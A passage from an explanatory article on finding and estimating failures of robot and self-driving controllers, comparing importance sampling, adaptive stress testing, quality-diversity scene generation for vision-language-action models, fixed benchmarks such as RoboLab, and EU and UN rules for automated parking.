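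*w* = the product over all time steps of p(*x*ₜ|*s*ₜ)/*q*(*x*ₜ|*s*ₜ)

The probabilities of how the robot and its surroundings respond appear in both the ordinary and the altered distribution, so they cancel and the tester doesn't need to know them.

Although the network outputs only one bell curve at a time, it can represent several kinds of failure. For example, it can push a pendulum further in whichever direction it already leans. Small mismatches multiply over many steps, however. If *q* is 5% too low at each of 200 steps, the final weight is at least about 17,000 times too large, so the network has to fit well throughout the run.

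In each training round, SPAIS keeps a set of runs and generates new candidates with the current network. It uses Metropolis–Hastings to decide whether each candidate replaces an old run, with a smooth score in place of the yes-or-no failure condition. It then trains the network to make the disturbances in the updated set more likely. The final estimate uses the weighted runs from every round.

Delecki and colleagues compared four methods in ten trials of 50,000 runs each. One of them, PG-AIS, trains its sampling distribution with reinforcement learning. The table shows the average error as a share of the true probability, which they estimated from ten million ordinary runs.

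| System | Failures per million runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car and pedestrian | 59 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 22 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 66 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

Plain sampling would need more than a million runs to match SPAIS's accuracy on the F-16. The pendulum test could not have shown much better accuracy than it did, because the "true" probability was estimated from ten million ordinary runs with only about 200 falls, which leaves it uncertain by about 7%. SPAIS's advantage over the cross-entropy method is least certain for the two aircraft, where both methods' results varied a lot between trials.

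The cross-entropy method had the same problem as in the two-sided example. It learned to push the pendulum in only one direction, and its estimates were about 54% too low. The spread between trials was only five percentage points, so a tester who repeated the method ten times would have seen consistent answers and no sign of the error.

Newer methods try to prevent this by using more flexible distributions. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) train a flow on ordinary outcomes, then look for failures in the flow's latent space, where outcomes follow a simpler, bell-shaped distribution. The tester can reuse the flow when the definition of failure changes, but training it for their F-16 model took a million ordinary runs. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains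 several flows together and pushes them apart so that they spread over different kinds of failure. The method needs neither gradients nor known failures to start, and its estimates of very small probabilities were accurate and stable on a set of reliability problems.

An upper limit on the failure probability may be more useful than a best estimate for deciding whether to deploy a robot. DNV describes how to compute such a limit from weighted runs, at a chosen confidence level such as 99.9%. In tests with a car's cruise control and a drone, importance sampling gave tighter limits than plain sampling. The confidence level accounts only for random sampling error, so the limit can still be too low if the simulator or the assumed operating conditions are wrong.

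## Alternatives that search without a posterior

The samplers described so far are designed to return common failures more often than rare ones. Other searches give up this goal to be simpler or to find more extreme failures, more varied failures, or scenarios the tester had not thought of.

### Keeping the most extreme random runs

The simplest alternative is to run the controller on *N* tasks from the prior and keep the *k* runs with the most extreme behaviour. Zhou and colleagues compared this with RoCUS by looking for the straightest paths of the hand-written arena controller. When they raised *N* without changing *k*, the paths became straighter but the examples became more alike. The clear corridor along the diagonal didn't show up with a small *N*, and with a large *N* it was completely empty, without the extra obstacles at its ends that had pointed to the tail effect. In the swerving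 example, the ten worst of 100 runs would nearly all involve pedestrians, while the ten worst of 10,000 would mostly involve farm animals.

Zhou and colleagues also object to the sharp cut-off, because a run just inside it counts as much as the most extreme run and a run just outside it does not count at all. The RoCUS score falls gradually instead.

Both problems are fairly easy to reduce. If the tester keeps a fixed share of the runs, such as the top 5%, a larger *N* gives more examples without making them more extreme. The share then controls how extreme the examples are, much as *α* does. To avoid the cut-off, the tester can use rejection sampling, which draws from the RoCUS posterior without a random walk.

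The last objection in RoCUS is that top-*k* selection is very inefficient because it discards *N* − *k* runs, while RoCUS can keep every sample after the burn-in. This is true for rare behaviour but misleading for the settings used in the paper. Assuming, as before, 20 steps per nearly independent layout, the 5,000 samples kept from each walk are equivalent to about 250 independent ones. With *α* at 10%, 10,000 random runs would include 1,000 independent examples from the top tenth. On these assumptions, the walk yields more independent examples only when *α* is below 2.5%.

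The tester can also use the same random runs for every behaviour, sorting them by length, then by jerk, then by clearance, whereas each RoCUS chain serves only one target. Five searches of 10,000 runs take 50,000 runs per controller. If the tester used a single random sample of that size instead, the break-even point would fall to an *α* of 0.5%. The discarded runs also show what the controller ordinarily does, and RoCUS itself needs a set of ordinary runs to calculate *σ*.

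When the simulator is fast and the behaviour appears in at least 1% or so of runs, it makes sense to start with a large random sample. The tester can then switch to a guided search for any behaviour that proves too rare to find this way.

### Looking for the worst or the most likely failure

Falsification searches for any run that breaks a stated requirement. Manganaris and colleagues note that it differs logically from verification by a single negation, but is easier because the search doesn't have to be exhaustive. Many falsification tools minimise a robustness score, which falls below zero once a run breaks the requirement. These tools therefore tend to return the most severe violation they can find, whether or not it is likely.

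Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the target as the sequence of disturbances that solves

maximise ∏ₜ p(*x*ₜ|*s*ₜ), subject to the run ending in failure

where *x*ₜ is the disturbance at time *t* and *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbances and receives these rewards:

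- log p(*x*ₜ|*s*ₜ) at each step, so that likely disturbances cost it less
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- minus the miss distance if it doesn't, for example how far apart two aircraft stayed

Adding the log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent with the highest total reward has found the most likely failure, provided the bonus is large enough. Making a failure worse does not increase the reward.

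The method needs very little access to the system. Lee and colleagues used it to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so their agent chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and returned to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds from the start.

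A search for failures in the ACAS X collision avoidance system covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction. In others, the pilot briefly manoeuvred in the wrong direction before complying. The encounters were ones likely to lead to a near collision, and the search was designed to cause one, so the 18% is not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails. Finding no near collision in the other 82 encounters does not prove that they were safe.

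Lee and colleagues also built a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for the most likely failure of one that the other avoids. Zhou and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison for software updates, but Lee and colleagues' version compares only failures.

The most likely failure can look very different from a typical one. The pendulum from the section on gradients falls if 50 random pushes, each with a standard deviation of 1, add up to enough in one direction. The most likely sequence that makes it fall has 50 identical pushes of 0.71. In a typical fall, the pushes would vary widely around that average, and about 12 of the 50 would go the other way. An engineer who saw only the most likely sequence might conclude that the controller is vulnerable to steady pushing, and add a filter that doesn't help with irregular pushes.

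The search also tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Delecki and colleagues call this the main drawback of falsification methods. The near-identical lunar lander failures in the previous section are an example.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found the same repetition in tests of a self-driving car at a crosswalk. Many of the collisions were also unavoidable, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, so they counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken a set of formal driving rules for more than a chosen share of the run. In the original search, the car was not at fault in the most common kind of collision. With the new condition, it had broken the rules in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. To reduce repetition, they added a separate reward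 for failures whose paths differed from the best ones already found.

Rewarding an agent for likely disturbances can also teach it to choose only those and never find a failure, according to Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. The miss distance normally prevents this, but a tester may not have a suitable one. Koren and Kochenderfer used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems where rewards give little guidance, and found failures at a simulated crosswalk without using the distance between car and pedestrian.

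A worst-case or most-likely search is the better choice when one example is enough, for instance to reproduce a bug or to show that a design breaks a requirement. Estimating the whole failure distribution is more useful when the tester needs the range of failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that this also yields individual failures, from which the tester can pick the most likely.

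### Quality-diversity search and Q-DEG

Quality-diversity search is designed to find many different failures. It divides the possible outcomes into cells, according to features that the tester chooses, and builds an archive of the strongest example found in each cell. A new failure in an empty cell is valuable even if the search has already found a more severe failure elsewhere.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies quality diversity search to VLA models. Its method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that describe a simulated scene, including the object positions, the camera's position and angle, the light's position and the table's colour. If a change makes the scene stop matching the instruction, for example by moving a bowl that should be "next to the plate", a separate program moves the objects as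 little as possible to restore the match.

The robot attempts each scene four times. Q-DEG records the failure rate, along with the model's internal activations at the start of each attempt, taken from the last layer before the one that produces the action. Zhao and colleagues call these activations the model's "first impression" of the scene. They consist of thousands of numbers, so the method compresses them to two, which set the scene's position on a 100 by 100 grid.

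An optimiser called CMA-ES draws the scenes from a bell curve over the 25 numbers and gradually reshapes the curve towards scenes with high scores. Used alone, it would concentrate on whatever causes most failures. Q-DEG scores each scene by its failure rate minus a threshold for its cell, which starts at zero. Each time a scene's failure rate exceeds the threshold, the threshold moves a tenth of the way towards that rate. If every scene in a cell fails three times out of four, the first scores 0.75, the second scores 0.675, and the eighth scores about half as much as the first. This decline increasingly steers the search elsewhere.

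If all four attempts fail, Q-DEG sets the failure rate to zero. Zhao and colleagues want to retrain the model on its own successes in difficult scenes, and a scene without a success gives them nothing to train on. This makes sense for training but is a serious drawback for safety testing, because a scene in which the robot fails 95% of the time has about an 81% chance of producing four failures in a row and being counted as harmless.

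Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with CMA-ES alone and with random scenes close to the standard ones. Each method had 3,200 attempts, enough for 800 scenes. All three methods found hundreds of scenes in which the model both failed and succeeded at least once. CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG for two of the three models, but Q-DEG found more for π₀.₅, the most robust of the three. Q-DEG's scenes were also the most varied, based on a comparison of their opening images using a separate vision model.

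Scenes that look different can still cause the same failure. A robot might miss the bowl for the same reason under a red light and a blue one. The activations have a similar limitation, since they describe how the model responds to the scene before the robot moves, not what goes wrong afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues retrained on the shortest successful attempt from each difficult scene and a tenth of the original training data. They then tested the models on the standard tasks and on three held-out sets of difficult scenes, one from each method. The table gives each model's success rate on each test and its average over all four.

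| Model and test | Before retraining | Random scenes | CMA-ES scenes | Q-DEG scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π₀-FAST, standard tasks | 96.8% | 68.6% | 82.6% | 89.6% |
| π₀-FAST, average | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, standard tasks | 96.2% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, average | 61.3% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π₀.₅, standard tasks | 98.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
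| π₀.₅, average | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG had the best average for every model, although the averages include scenes of the kind it generates. The random scenes give a fairer comparison with CMA-ES because neither method generated them. On those scenes, models retrained with Q-DEG succeeded 5 to 11 percentage points more often than models retrained with CMA-ES. The benefit was small for π₀-FAST, which gained less than two points on the CMA-ES and Q-DEG scenes and lost seven on the standard tasks.

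They also tested π₀.₅ on a real arm that had to move its gripper to the correct bowl, with 20 trials for each model and task. The model retrained with Q-DEG outperformed the others, which often moved to the same wrong place. A trial counted as a success once the gripper was around the rim of the bowl, so the test didn't measure whether the robot could lift it.

An archive suits a tester who wants varied training data or a list of different weaknesses, and who has no reliable task prior. A carelessly chosen prior could be worse than none. When Zhao and colleagues drew all 25 numbers uniformly from their permitted ranges, π₀-FAST failed so consistently that they found no scenes with both successes and failures. A posterior based on that prior would mostly describe a robot in strange surroundings.

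### Predicting which scenes will fail

*FATE-VLA* also looks for varied failures, but without an archive of cells. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, train a small statistical model on the scenes tested so far to predict which new ones will fail. One version generates a batch of candidate scenes and runs the one with the highest value of

*w* × predicted probability of failure + (1 − *w*) × distance from earlier scenes

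The distance is measured to the nearest earlier scene and rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weight *w* grows from near 0 to 0.85 during the test, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on likely failures. Another version sorts the candidates by distance and runs the first one that the model predicts will fail.

Kanwal and colleagues tested four VLA models on picking up one of seven objects in simulation. The table gives the median number of failures in 200 tests across ten repetitions. The middle column shows the results of a search that always picks the candidate furthest from earlier scenes.

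| Model | Random scenes | Distance only | Best version with predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EO-1 | 73 | 76 | 120 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 71 | 73 | 131 |
| π₀ | 108 | 111 | 147 |
| OpenVLA | 191 | 191 | 195 |

Distance alone added almost nothing, so nearly all of the gain came from the predictions. This is consistent with the Q-DEG results, where the search rewarded both variety and failure. OpenVLA failed so often that no search was needed. Random testing found at least 71 failures even for the other models, so these results are only weak evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 runs.

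Concentrating on predicted failures can also reduce the variety of failures found. For GR00T-N1.6, the version that sorts candidates found the most failures, but these involved about six of the seven objects on average, compared with nearly all seven under random testing. The weighted version found 126 failures and still covered nearly all the objects.

Kanwal and colleagues tested the same GR00T-N1.6 model on two sets of scenes and describe the result as a drop in success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. Only the choice of scenes changed, so 64.4% is still the figure to use for how often the model succeeds on random scenes.

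### Working backwards from a described behaviour

These searches can only vary what the tester has already put into the simulator, but a language model can suggest other things to vary. *ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a behaviour and a description of it, such as "vehicle changed lanes", and asks a language model what could have caused it. The answers include an approaching ambulance, a slow truck and debris on the road. The language model then discards implausible causes, picks the necessary objects from the simulator's library, and writes a program that sets up the scene and controls when events happen.

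ReGen can also suggest causes that are hard to describe as obstacle positions. A car might brake because its GPS signal is faulty, or stay still at a green light because its driver is distracted. About 80% of attempts to generate a driving scenario produced a working one, and the rate was slightly lower for robot arms. Some attempts failed because the simulator couldn't represent what the idea required, such as a shelf opening or frozen vegetables thawing.

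ReGen, like RoCUS, looks for tasks that lead to a given behaviour, but it gets them from a language model. In its driving scenarios, the car follows a route fixed in advance. The model supplies a reason why a sensible driver might take that route, but this doesn't show that a particular controller would. The model would probably not have predicted that the arm's elbow was catching on the divider, or that the arena formula makes the robot curve round obstacles it has already passed. The tester has to run the controller to find such quirks.

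Nguyen and colleagues ran driving controllers in a separate test of dangerous scenarios. They took the hostile road users from ChatScene, an earlier method based on a language model, and placed them in new situations. When an obstacle appeared during a turn, the collision rate was 83% with ReGen, compared with 70% with ChatScene. In the other three types of scenario, the two methods' collision rates differed by at most two percentage points.

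ReGen also gives no probabilities. Protesters in the road and a red light are both plausible reasons for a car to stop, but red lights are far more common. The method is therefore most useful when the tester is deciding what the task prior should include. If its output includes GPS errors, the tester can add them to the simulator, estimate how common they are from data, and then sample.

### Common failures and rare catastrophes

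Each scene in a quality-diversity archive takes up one cell, whether the robot will meet it every day or never. An archive with 90 of its 100 cells full may cover a very small share of the failures in service, if the common failures belong in the ten empty cells. A tester who has a prior can at least calculate each scene's prior density and look at the most likely scenes first.

Posterior samples have the opposite weakness, because they rarely include very improbable tasks, even ones in which the robot would kill someone. With the settings of the commuting example, a one-in-a-million task would make up at most about one in 36,000 samples, so 5,000 RoCUS samples would probably not include it. A worst-case search is more likely to find it, because each step towards a more dangerous run improves the score, however unlikely the run is. But the search still needs milder versions of the danger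 to guide it. If the robot fails only under one exact combination of conditions and behaves perfectly otherwise, any of these searches would need luck to find the failure.

These searches can also supply starting points for a random walk. Falsification can provide a first failure, and an archive can provide several that look different. Starting chains from different failures reduces the risk of missing a whole group, although the groups may still appear in the wrong proportions.

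A tester may also want to know how well the controller performs across all conditions, including the safe ones. *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (2021) describes a search for this purpose. The search fits a statistical model of the controller's performance and runs the next test where the model is most uncertain or least accurate.

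## Comparison with hand-designed task-completion tests

Unlike a set of posterior samples, a task-completion test measures how often a controller succeeds on a fixed list of tasks. The measured success rate depends on which tasks are chosen and what counts as success, and its precision depends on the number of runs.

### Success conditions and error bars

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends that a robot signal when it has finished, so that it can't pass by wandering over the goal. The robot succeeds if it is then close enough to the goal, measured along the shortest available route so that it can't pass from the wrong side of a wall. The default limit is twice the robot's width, or 0.4 metres for the robot in the paper's standard scenarios. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language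 Navigation* (2026), tests of robots that follow directions in ordinary language typically allow 3 metres, so a robot that stops 2 metres from the goal would pass there but fail under the 0.4-metre limit.

For their standard scenarios, Anderson and colleagues drew start and goal points at random in simulated buildings, usually more than 100 pairs per scene, and published the lists. A fixed list is also a kind of task prior, because it gives equal weight to every task on the list and none to any other. Adding ten easy tasks therefore raises a robot's score even if the robot hasn't changed.

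The error bar depends mainly on the number of runs. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, from July 2026, gives an example using the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates the interval directly from the binomial distribution. If a policy succeeds in 90% of 70 runs, the 95% interval for its true success rate is 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 runs, it narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%.

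Comparing two controllers takes even more runs, because both success rates are uncertain. If one controller truly succeeds 85% of the time and the other 90%, the tester needs about 680 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Success weighted by path length

To take wasteful paths into account, Anderson and colleagues recommend success weighted by path length, or SPL:

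SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ × *ℓ*ᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, *ℓ*ᵢ)

Here *S*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails, *ℓ*ᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the robot's path. A failed run scores 0. A successful run scores 1 if it follows the shortest path and 0.5 if its path is twice as long. The 2026 navigation survey still calls SPL a key metric.

SPL is a fairer measure of detours than the straight-line measures in RoCUS. If obstacles block the direct route, *ℓ*ᵢ is the length of the shortest path around them, so the robot loses points only for distance beyond that length.

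But the average hides where the waste occurs. Suppose three controllers each cross 100 arena layouts:

| Controller | What it does | SPL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Takes the shortest path in 90 layouts and one twice as long in the other 10 | 0.95 |
| B | Takes a path 5% too long in every layout | 0.95 |
| C | Takes the shortest path in 95 layouts and fails in the other 5 | 0.95 |

Someone choosing between these controllers would want to know which layouts A handles badly and where C fails, but the score shows neither. Zhou and colleagues say RoCUS is meant to avoid this kind of averaging, among other things. Anderson and colleagues suggest also reporting the distribution of *ℓ*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ, which would distinguish A from B but wouldn't show what A's ten bad layouts have in common. A tester could find out by using *ℓ*/*p* as the behaviour function and sampling layouts where it is low. This requires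 a shortest-path calculation for each layout, which is easy in a flat arena.

SPL also favours some habits that a tester might dislike. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL rewards tight turns round obstacles, even when a wider turn would be faster, and doesn't penalise pausing or pivoting on the spot. In the RoCUS arena, SPL would favour the imitation network's habit of turning close to obstacles, as long as the network reached the goal.

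Scores from different sets of tasks aren't comparable either, as *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes, because a short path leaves less room for error. A half-metre detour reduces the score to 0.67 on a 1-metre path, but only to 0.98 on a 20-metre one.

### RoboLab's 120 tasks

NVIDIA's RoboLab, released in April 2026, includes a fixed test and a posterior analysis. For each task in the test, a person arranges objects on a simulated table, writes an instruction and defines the final state that counts as success. The test has 64 simple tasks, 39 moderate ones and 17 complex ones. Yang and colleagues tested five policies that had learned to control the arm from real-world recordings rather than in the simulator. Each policy attempted every task ten times, which made 1,200 runs per policy.

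The best of the five, π₀.₅, succeeded in 28.0% of its runs, and the others in 3.4% to 15.5%. Newer systems have done much better, and AMP1, the top entry on the leaderboard NVIDIA maintains, succeeded in 2,579 of 3,000 runs (86.0%). A fixed test makes such progress easy to see, but its tasks are public, so developers can tune their systems to them. The test also becomes less useful for ranking as scores approach 100%.

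Some of the successes involved mistakes. In one run, the robot had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin, and it put an orange in with them. The run still counted as a success because the success condition covered only the bottles. RoboLab also logs wrong grasps, dropped objects and collisions, and gives partial credit for completed steps. On the complex tasks, π₀.₅ succeeded 13.5% of the time but earned 44% of the available credit, so it often completed some of the steps in tasks it failed.

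Ten runs are too few to judge a single task. Yang and colleagues put the 95% interval at about ±30 percentage points for a success rate near 50% and ±19 points for one near 90%. They recommend at least 100 runs for conclusions about individual tasks.

The overall rate of 28.0% is much more precise. With 1,200 independent runs, it would be accurate to about ±2.5 points for these 120 tasks, but it is less certain for household tasks in general. If the measured success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the interval widens to about ±5 points. Even that assumes the 120 tasks are a random sample of all household tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues chose them by hand.

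The choice of tasks matters even more when results are broken down by category. The success rate of π₀.₅ generally fell as tasks involved more steps, but it was about 20% at seven steps and 0% at neighbouring lengths. Yang and colleagues traced this jump to a single task, putting cubes and blocks in a bin, which repeats one easy action and requires little planning.

### Neural posterior estimation in RoboLab

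To analyse the effect of varied conditions, Yang and colleagues used neural posterior estimation, which trains a network on pairs of scenes and outcomes:

1. Choose scene settings *θ*, such as how far each camera is from its normal position. Run the policy and record the outcome *x*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
2. Train a network to output a probability distribution *q*(*θ*|*x*) over the settings for each outcome, by minimising −(1/*N*) Σ log *q*(*θ*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ).
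3. Give the trained network an outcome and draw settings from its distribution. Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 settings for *x* = 1.

The quantity in step 2 is large when the network gives a low density to settings that occurred with that outcome. The network can't raise the density everywhere, because the total probability has to be one. The quantity is smallest when the density matches the distribution of settings for each outcome, and with enough runs this gives the posterior. Yang and colleagues wanted the posterior under a uniform prior, so they reweighted the samples by the same kind of ratio that corrects an old task prior.

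RoCUS also samples from a posterior over scenes, but it runs the controller again for every proposal and starts a new random walk for each target. A trained network needs no further runs. The tester can switch its target from success to failure immediately and, with suitable training, could switch to any other outcome in the log, such as a success that included a wrong grasp. However, the network learns only from runs that the tester already has. If a behaviour appears in one run in 10,000, the training data will contain almost no examples, and the method does not guide new runs towards it.

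When a test has only one or two settings and a yes-or-no outcome, a tester could also plot the successful runs. A network becomes more useful when many settings vary together.

### What the wrist camera and object positions showed

Successful runs clustered where the wrist camera was close to its normal position. The external camera could move further without causing as many failures, and π₀.₅ succeeded in 85% of runs when it was moved, compared with 60% when the wrist camera was moved. Success peaked when the object was about half a metre from the robot's base, which Yang and colleagues suggest reflects the arm's reach.

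These findings come from two simple tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. Yang and colleagues ran ten episodes for each camera condition, which probably means 20 runs per camera and policy across the two tasks. If so, π₀.₅ succeeded 17 times with the external camera moved and 12 times with the wrist camera moved. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that gap about one time in six. But all three policies in this test did worse with the wrist camera moved, and their combined results would be very unlikely by chance.

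The shapes of the estimated distributions are less reliable than this comparison. The camera measure adds the distance moved in metres to the rotation in radians, so a displacement of 0.1 could mean 10 centimetres or about 6 degrees. The peak in the distribution for objects could partly reflect where most of them started. The reweighting is supposed to remove this effect, but it relies on an estimate of how often each position occurred, and that estimate is rough when there are few runs.

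NVIDIA later said the method pinpoints which variable is responsible for a drop in performance. Yang and colleagues describe the results partly as associations and partly as influences on performance. If the researchers set each variable at random, a sufficiently strong association shows that changing the variable affects success, but not how. The wrist camera might matter because the policy uses it to judge the final approach to an object, or because its view changes more for the same displacement.

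Yang and colleagues looked only at the distribution for success, which doesn't show how good a policy is. Suppose the wrist camera is in place for half of the runs and moved for the other half, and two invented policies perform as follows:

| Policy | Success, camera in place | Success, camera moved | Share of successes with camera moved | Share of failures with camera moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
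| Strong | 90% | 30% | 25% | 87.5% |
| Weak | 9% | 3% | 25% | 52% |

The distribution for success looks the same for both policies, because each is three times as likely to succeed with the camera in place. Their failures are very different, so fixing the camera mount would prevent most of the strong policy's failures but would hardly help the weak policy. For debugging, it therefore makes sense to look at the distribution for failure alongside the ordinary success rates.

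### Do the rankings hold on real robots?

Yang and colleagues compared their results with those from RoboArena, where evaluators test policies on real robot arms and rate them with Elo scores. The policies ranked in the same order on both benchmarks.

The comparison included only four policies: π₀.₅, π₀-FAST, π₀ and PaliGemma. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. Three of the four are closely related, and their success rates in RoboLab were 28.0%, 15.5% and 5.0%. Ranking these correctly doesn't show that the simulator could distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by a few points. Matching rankings also don't show that a policy with a 28.0% success rate in RoboLab would succeed at that rate on a real table.

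### The two approaches side by side

The table compares a fixed test like RoboLab's with posterior sampling as in RoCUS.

| | Hand-designed test | Posterior sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the tester fixes | Tasks, success condition, number of runs | Task prior, behaviour function, target, *α* |
| What comes out | A success rate with an error bar | Tasks and trajectories that show the behaviour |
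| What claim it supports | The controller succeeds about this often on these tasks | These are typical situations in which the controller behaves this way, if the prior is right and the sampler has mixed |
| Cost | 1,200 runs per policy in RoboLab, plus the work of making the tasks | 10,000 runs per controller and behaviour in RoCUS, plus the work of writing the prior and the behaviour function |
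| Comparability between controllers | High, because all of them attempt the same tasks | Low, because each gets its own set of tasks |
| Blind spots | Situations missing from the list, and faults that the success condition ignores | How often the behaviour occurs, behaviours nobody measured, and tasks that the prior excludes or the walk misses |

Comparing only the number of runs understates the difference in testing time for large policies. A RoCUS run in the arena takes at most about a second, while successful runs in RoboLab's variation tests mostly took between 10 and 40 seconds. At 20 seconds each, 10,000 runs would take about 56 hours on a single simulator running in real time, and the tester would have to repeat them for each behaviour.

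Posterior samples are hard to compare between controllers because RoCUS measures each controller against its own ordinary runs. In the arm experiments, the reinforcement-learning network's smoothest sampled runs were still about three times as jerky as the tree planner's ordinary ones. A tester could compare two controllers fairly by running both on a combined set with equal numbers of tasks sampled for each. Using only the tasks sampled for one controller would put it at a disadvantage, because those tasks were selected for its poor performance.

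Developers can also save these tasks as a fixed test. If a sampler finds 20 layouts that cause large detours, the developer can run every new version of the controller on the same 20. The developer can use the success rate to check whether a repair worked and whether a later update undid it, but not to estimate the success rate in deployment.

A fixed test is better for ranking controllers or making a pass-or-fail decision. Two laboratories can run the same tasks and check each other's results. A buyer can compare ten systems by one number, and an inspector can set the required score before seeing any results. Posterior samples have no built-in pass mark. They also depend on choices that are hard for an outsider to check, so a manufacturer could make a robot look good by choosing a prior in which difficult situations rarely occur.

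Fixed tests may soon take people much less work to make. RoboLab can already use a language model to write new scenes and tasks. *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) generates whole furnished rooms from a written description, with an average of 71 objects per room, 96% of which stay in place under simulated gravity. Another program then checks whether the robot has completed its task. This makes it practical to test in thousands of rooms instead of a few dozen. In the study's user survey, 205 people judged whether the rooms looked realistic, but this doesn't measure how common such rooms are. Without that information, a robot's average score across the generated tests can't stand for its performance in real homes.

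### An official test for self-parking cars

The European Union's rules for automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and it finds a space by itself, show what each kind of evidence could contribute to an official decision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) came into force on 24 March 2026 and lets manufacturers sell cars with this feature in unlimited numbers. Earlier rules allowed only 1,500 registrations of each type per year. An authority must first approve the system, and the car may drive itself at up to 30 km/h.

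The regime centres on a hand-designed test. In one scenario, testers place the smallest object the system is supposed to detect in the car's path, at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve, near the top of a downward ramp or in the centre of a parking space. The car has to stop, then continue once the object is gone. Other scenarios involve crossing objects, covered sensors and lost wireless connections. The authority sets the criteria for passing and can ask for more scenarios.

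If the car stops correctly at all eight locations, this is useful evidence about eight situations the regulators consider important, but weak evidence about the overall rate. Even if the situations had been chosen at random, eight successes would only support a true rate above about 63%, by the same calculation that gives 83% for 20 successes in 20.

The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, treats its track and road tests as a minimum. Manufacturers must also generate scenarios that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and document how they did it. Posterior sampling could generate some of these scenarios. A manufacturer could vary the position of a pram, the parked cars around it and the lighting, then sample combinations in which the car passes unusually close to the pram. The regulation's valet-parking rules also require an efficient route and a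 safe distance from other road users, both of which RoCUS can measure on a trajectory.

Under the regulation, manufacturers have to support their assumptions about scenarios with evidence, such as driving data or accident records, but the values used in critical scenarios shouldn't be limited to those already in a database. A prior that only reproduces the recorded data wouldn't be enough, so the manufacturer would have to extend it to plausible situations that nobody has recorded.

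Simulation can't replace the required physical tests, and the manufacturer has to show that the simulator's results agree with physical ones. Sampled scenarios would therefore be most useful for deciding what else to try on the track. The authority already chooses combinations of speed, object type and other test parameters, and it could include some that the sampler found. Manufacturers must also show that the system is no riskier than human driving, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. This requires estimates of how often failures happen, which neither a short fixed test nor a set of posterior samples can provide.

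A planned United Nations regulation would rely less on fixed tests. According to a report from a March 2026 session of the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, published by GlobalAutoRegs, the draft puts more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. UN News (2026) adds that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The regulation would probably give manufacturers more room to use sampled scenarios in their safety arguments.
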